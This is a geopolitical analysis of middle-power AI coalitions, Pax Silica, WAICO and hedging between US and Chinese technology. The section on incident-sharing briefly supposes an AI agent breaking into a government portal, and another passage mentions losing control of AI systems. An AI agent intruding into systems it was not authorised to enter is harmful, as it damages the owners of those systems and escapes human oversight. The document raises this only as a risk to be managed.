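Brookings estimates that even its limited plan for industrial AI would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds can provide only tens of billions. It suggests a European bond for AI, but changes to the EU's long-term budget need unanimity, and the EU is due to start repaying its pandemic borrowing in 2028. Joint purchasing would fill part of the gap, though a government that buys a Japanese robot instead of a cheaper Chinese one still pays the difference.

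In November, after Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin had met in Shenzhen, the foreign affairs columnist Gideon Rachman warned that smaller nations were already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI would make this worse (The Straits Times, *The trouble with the middle powers project*, 2026). In a Spanish version of the column, Búsqueda's *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*, he sees little prospect that Europe, Japan or anyone else will catch up in AI, because the leading American companies have so much more capital and computing power. He also thinks middle powers will struggle to become independent in energy and diplomacy.

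Rachman doesn't entirely dismiss cooperation among middle powers. He credits European countries with financing Ukraine after American funding ended, and mentions the fighter aircraft that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing together. The aircraft project is a useful comparison because it has three partners and a defined product, much as Brookings recommends. Supporters of a coalition can also accept his main point about AI, since Brookings proposes only to make it harder for the superpowers to dictate terms, not to match them. That aim is more attainable, but nobody has shown how much money it would take.

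The United States might punish middle powers for trying to form a coalition. Brookings expects it could attach conditions to exports of advanced chips, restrict how foreign customers use American cloud services, or use Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. It could also remind allies that they depend on it for defense. Brookings advises members to present the coalition as a way to make supply chains more reliable, and to stockpile chips.

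American companies need European lithography machines and Korean memory, which gives both sides a reason for restraint. Unity has worked at least once. When Trump threatened to invade Greenland and impose tariffs on countries that opposed him, European leaders supported Denmark and prepared to retaliate with trade measures of their own. Financial markets also reacted badly, and Trump settled for a stronger security pact. But the Europeans were defending territory, and they seem unlikely to risk a trade war over a delayed AI model unless the delay left their hospitals open to attack.

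### Why safety cooperation is easier

Many of these objections are weaker when countries cooperate on safety instead of industry. Twenty governments can use the same safety test result without any of them having less of it. Ministers don't have to decide which country gets a factory. If a member leaves, the others can continue the work and keep using the methods it shared.

Middle powers could also afford such a coalition. Based on their founding budgets, the safety institutes of Australia, Canada, Singapore and South Korea together have roughly a third of what Britain's institute spends in a year. If one specialised in cyberattacks, another in biological risks and a third in safeguards in Asian languages, they could cover much more for the same money. They would have to trust each other's work, which the alliance's shared evaluation standards are meant to make possible. Their laws could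 still differ. Liu favours "functional equivalence", in which countries use different rules and technical methods to reach the same level of security.

Safety work is also less likely to provoke Washington, because the United States belongs to the international network of testing institutes and has an interest in learning about dangerous faults. Beijing is willing to discuss AI safety too. In November Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, days after signing a declaration of the American-led Pax Silica, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. Australia would have found it much harder to agree with both powers on whose chips to buy.

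Middle powers could begin with an agreement to warn each other about AI incidents. If a developer tells Australia that an AI agent has broken into a government portal, Australian officials could pass the technical details to Canada, Germany and Japan, which may be running the same software. They wouldn't need a frontier model or permission from the United States to do this. A member would have to admit an embarrassing failure to its partners, but they would have good reason to share details of their own incidents later.

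Access to unreleased models is harder to arrange. Ten institutes could ask for it together and have one laboratory run the tests, so that a company would face one request instead of ten. The White House could still refuse, as it did with Britain in September. Safety cooperation also becomes as difficult as industrial cooperation once members try to keep a dangerous model off their markets. Companies that use the model would object, and any member that still allowed its sale could attract their business.

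## Choosing between an American and a Chinese bloc

Many governments that might join a coalition of middle powers already belong to a larger group led by one of the superpowers. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for AI, and in June 2026 it brought a wider group of countries together in support of an AI Opportunity Statement. China's World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) followed in July.

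| | Pax Silica Declaration | AI Opportunity Statement | WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 7 | 35 | 29 |
| Latest known total | 25 | 35 | At least 37 |
| Some of the members | Britain, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea | Bahrain, Qatar, United Arab Emirates, United States | Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Vietnam |
| Form | Non-binding declaration | Non-binding statement | Agreement that founds an international organisation |
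| Wording closest to safety | "Trustworthy systems" | "Secure and trusted" AI | "Beneficial, safe and fair" development |

### What Pax Silica offers and asks

According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), the first seven countries to sign the Pax Silica Declaration were Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed next (Hudson Institute, 2026), and India joined in February. Ten more members, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, joined at the second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Italy became the 25th signatory in July.

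The main benefit on offer is American technology. The signatories of the declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to "the full stack", from minerals and chips to finished applications. This reversed the policy of the Biden administration, which had wanted to let only its closest allies freely import large numbers of advanced chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that the new offer had so far come with no licensing requirements.

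"Endeavor" is a weak promise. When the June summit met, a US export order was keeping all foreigners, including those from member countries, from using Anthropic's two newest models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion that AI policy specialists held a month later. Participants said that many signatories wanted reassurance about future access to American models. Several asked what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public plan.

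The State Department has put little money into Pax Silica. In July it invited bids for three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to build a platform that records where chips and minerals come from and gets them through customs faster, starting in Panama. The maximum of $150 million is only 1.5 per cent of the planned investment in a single data centre project in Kazakhstan. The large sums are in private deals and export licences. The United States can grant a licence to a country outside Pax Silica or refuse one to a country inside it.

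Members' commitments are not enforceable. They say they intend to coordinate how they keep sensitive technology away from "countries or entities of concern", cooperate on screening foreign investment, and respond to unfairly subsidised exports. The declaration does not name China, but China is widely understood to be the target. Members also aim to build only networks and data centres that countries of concern do not control, which could be expensive for a country whose phone networks run on Chinese equipment.

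The AI Opportunity Statement requires even less of its signatories. They support "pro-innovation regulation", plan joint research and hope to attract venture capital and data centres, according to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. A government could sign it and still pass a strict law on frontier models, but American officials could then quote the statement when complaining about the law.

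Neither American text contains the word "safety". Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, said at the June summit that his government sees danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). That covers a stolen model or an attack on a power grid, but not the possibility that people lose control of an AI system, which some of the same governments had called a serious risk at Bletchley Park.

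Critics of Pax Silica call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean adds that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but he still thinks it is better placed than its alternatives. Being outside is awkward for Canada because Germany, its partner in the Sovereign Technology Alliance, has joined Pax Silica.

### What WAICO offers and asks

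China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will be based. No Western country has joined. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists ten African and twelve Asian founders, along with Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Russia, Serbia and Venezuela. Eight more countries, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

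WAICO is meant to align technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, reports that China also announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries.

This suits what many governments want. Before the UN's Global Dialogue in July, its organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A country with few engineers and no data centre has more immediate use for training places than for a test of the newest American model.

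It is less clear what members must do. The official summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO's principles and aims but no duties. Some participants in the July discussion called the launch an exercise in optics. They also thought few African countries had taken part, although ten of the 29 founders are African. They had better grounds for saying that China has so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomatic commitments.

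WAICO's stated aims include safety. According to the Chinese ministry, the organisation should keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The Chinese word usually translated as "safe" also means "secure", so the phrase may also cover state security. None of the functions that RCC lists involves testing models or reporting incidents. That month, a Chinese state research academy started an international initiative to pool tests of large models, but it did so at a UN agency's summit in Geneva, separately from WAICO. Pax Silica's stated aims do not include safety, and neither it nor WAICO has set up anything to make AI safer.

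### Kazakhstan's two memberships

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in late June. Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. The next day President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping at China's main AI conference and spoke second, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Tokayev said that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence."

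Kazakhstan earns about half of its export income from oil and wants AI to become an export industry. It has critical minerals and cheap electricity, but the technology comes mostly from the United States:

- Both national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips. The first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence.
- A planned group of data centres at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city, is to hold 100,000 AI processors, at a cost of up to $10 billion.
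- The two main Kazakh-language models build on models that the American company Meta released as open weights.
- Google has agreed to run part of its cloud service from Astana, the capital.

China's contribution is harder to measure. Local officials put Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan at a record $2.8 billion in 2025, but that figure covers all industries. Membership in WAICO gives Kazakhstan a role in shaping AI standards and could bring more technical cooperation and investment, according to The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026). Kazakhstan has offered to host the organisation's first meeting and a regional office.

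If Washington forced a choice, Kazakhstan would risk either its supply of chips or its relations with China, a powerful neighbour. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard, calls this a "very precarious spot". The data centres make Kazakhstan's position more precarious, because only a fraction of the planned capacity will be running in 2027 and the government still needs years of American chip deliveries.

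Kazakhstan is probably the only country that belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, as RUSI wrote on 22 October and Reuters had reported in August. The Astana Times, however, lists Qatar, a Pax Silica member since that group's first weeks, among WAICO's founders. RUSI's account seems more reliable because RUSI compared the two memberships, while the newspaper only listed some of the signatories.

### The American demand for exclusivity

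Washington first reacted in an unpublished State Department draft letter to the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Reuters described the draft in mid-August, in a story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). Officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urged countries to "choose deliberately". They also wrote that participation in Pax Silica could not coexist with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

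The draft had no date and did not name China, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it. According to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, the department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". But an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways".

In October the State Department took a similar position on the record. It told the Associated Press that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing ..." (Fortune, *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs*, 25 October 2026).

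The public statement carries more authority than the leaked draft, but it may require less. It covers partners in Pax Silica, whereas the draft covered all signatories of the wider statement. The word "substantively" also leaves room for a country to sign the WAICO agreement and then do very little. The department gave no deadline and did not say what a disloyal partner would lose. Removing a country from a non-binding declaration would do it little harm by itself, so the demand has force mainly if Washington also delays chips or access to models.

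Singapore could become the most important test of whether a country can belong to both blocs. It was one of the first seven signatories of Pax Silica, hosts a new Anthropic office, and says it is considering joining WAICO, according to the Associated Press report in Business Standard. Pax Silica would lose a supplier of minerals if it expelled Kazakhstan, but expelling Singapore would look like a quarrel with a close partner and might make other members wonder about their own position.

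It is also unclear how far the demand extends. Australia, another of the original seven, evidently did not think its November agreement to discuss AI safety with Beijing counted as joining a rival vision.

### Saudi Arabia's Chinese model and American chips

A country can also hedge through its companies without joining either bloc. In September the Saudi AI company Humain unveiled a platform built on an open model from a Chinese developer. Saudi Arabia also has a deal with Nvidia to expand its computing power with advanced American chips. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* does not list Saudi Arabia among the Gulf states that signed the statement in June.

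This form of hedging is harder for Washington to forbid, because the State Department's demand covers initiatives that governments join, and Humain chose a product. The United States could add a condition to its chip licences that bars Chinese models from American hardware, but compliance would be difficult to check, and the condition might push customers towards Chinese chips.

### What makes hedging possible

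Hedging means keeping useful relations with both superpowers so that neither can do too much damage by cutting ties. It works now partly because the two offer different things. American companies have the best chips and the most capable closed models, while Chinese companies publish good open-weight models that cost little to run. These models work on Nvidia hardware, so a customer can use products from both countries.

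Governments also benefit because both superpowers want partners. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated Press that China has to court other countries to build a coalition, whereas the United States already has a network of allies. He thinks this gives power to "swing countries" that could side with either one. China has paid for AI-related projects in at least 77 poorer countries, with Nigeria and Zambia among the largest recipients, according to the research group AidData. Indonesia, a WAICO founder, has the nickel and copper that both sides need. Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of its National Economic Council, wants it to belong to both groupings and "choose the best system".

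Close American allies hedge more quietly. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, expects Japan to stay with the United States on security and advanced chips but accept cheap Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy think Britain and Germany have less freedom, because they may need to align with Washington to get data centres and chips.

Buying from both sides doesn't always reduce a country's risk, though. Suppose each superpower has a 10 per cent chance of cutting the country off in a given year, and the two decisions are independent. If the country could run everything on either side's technology, it would have only a 1 per cent chance of losing service, because both would have to cut it off. But if it needs chips from one and models from the other, it loses service when either cuts it off. The chance of that is 19 per cent, nearly twice the risk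 of relying on one superpower for everything.

Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan are safer than the 19 per cent suggests, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that they have already downloaded. They could keep using it if an American company stopped serving its models, as happened in June. But they have no second source of advanced chips on a comparable scale, so they are not protected if Washington stops licensing the hardware.

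### Superpowers that restrict, sell or trade

How long countries can keep hedging depends on what the superpowers want from AI. *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (Leicht, July 2025) sets out three possible aims.

A superpower that expects AI to decide wars will share its best systems only with a small circle of partners, because any other country might leak them. Leicht thinks a middle power would then have to choose a patron, make itself too useful to drop, and prove that it can guard chips and models. According to Middle East AI News, the Emirati company G42 offered that kind of proof around the June summit, when it proposed a system that would continuously show the location and authorised use of the American chips in its data centres.

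If AI is more like oil, a superpower will want to sell as much of it as possible. Restricting sales will only lose it customers, and a middle power will need little more than money to buy access. Middle powers can hedge between the two blocs most easily in this world, which Leicht also expects to be the most stable and the fairest.

The third aim is influence. The superpower still exports AI but attaches conditions to turn customers into allies and take markets from its rival. A middle power can use the rivalry to get better terms until the seller enforces its conditions.

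Under this scheme, the United States pursued all three aims in 2026. It offered the "full stack" to win sales, issued the June export order for security, and demanded exclusivity to gain influence. These policies undermine each other. A country that gives up Chinese partnerships for American AI wants a reliable supply, so an order that cuts off loyal partners along with everyone else makes the exchange less attractive.

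China has mostly released its models openly. Leicht argued that it had no realistic way to restrict exports yet, because it was behind in both models and chips. But China may be becoming less open. Reuters reported in August that it was considering limits on foreign access to some advanced models, and the specialists in the July discussion saw Chinese developers moving towards more selective, staged releases. If the best Chinese models stopped being open, the hedgers would lose their cheapest protection, regardless of what the United States did.

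Three technical questions also matter in Leicht's account: how useful AI is in war, how far the best models stay ahead of open ones, and how scarce advanced chips remain. In mid-2025 he estimated that the leading open models were about half a year behind. A wider gap would make privileged access to American models more valuable, and more countries might then accept exclusivity to get it.

### When Washington and Beijing talk to each other

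Washington asks its partners to keep separate from China, but the two superpowers still deal with each other. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI, and in November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen.

There is a strong case that such talks sideline other countries. According to the UN's scientific panel on AI, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent. An agreement between the two would therefore cover about nine-tenths of that computing power without involving any other country. They could also agree to warn each other about a dangerous model without any obligation to warn Canada or Kenya.

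Better relations between the United States and China would probably also leave the swing countries with worse offers but more freedom. These countries get their influence from the rivalry, and if the superpowers settled their differences, each would have less reason to offer minerals deals, training places or cheap chips. But Washington would find it harder to explain why Kazakhstan must not join an organisation with China while American officials were holding their own talks with Beijing.

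The opposing view is that the superpowers need an agenda for talks, and that other countries have already prepared much of it. Participants in the July discussion noted that the categories of danger in the International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley Park, now appear in Chinese AI law. They also thought that this report and the UN panel's first report, both led by Yoshua Bengio, had helped different international forums converge on the same risks. American and Chinese negotiators can therefore start from a list of risks that neither government imposed on the other.

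Participants were sceptical that the UN could achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond to an incident involving an open-weight model and how to report AI risks that threaten the whole financial system. Both are technical enough for work by other countries to be useful. Before two governments can promise to report the same incidents, someone has to define an incident and show how to detect one. Britain's institute and its partners have been working on how to test AI agents.

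So far, middle powers have influenced the vocabulary of AI safety more visibly than any decision. The United States withheld its support from the second edition of the safety report. The international network of testing institutes includes the United States but not China, so the methods its members agree on carry no authority in China. Convening other countries has also become less effective. The G7 countries updated the reporting scheme for Japan's Hiroshima Process in May 2026, but the texts their leaders adopted in France a month later did not mention it.

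The sidelining argument is therefore stronger on the question of who decides how AI develops. Middle powers have a better chance of influencing how the two sides measure and describe danger, provided some of them can work with both. Singapore is well placed to work with both. It belongs to the testing network and to Pax Silica, and if it joined WAICO, it could take the network's methods to a forum where China pays attention. But under the State Department's October position, Singapore could lose its place in Pax Silica if it joined.
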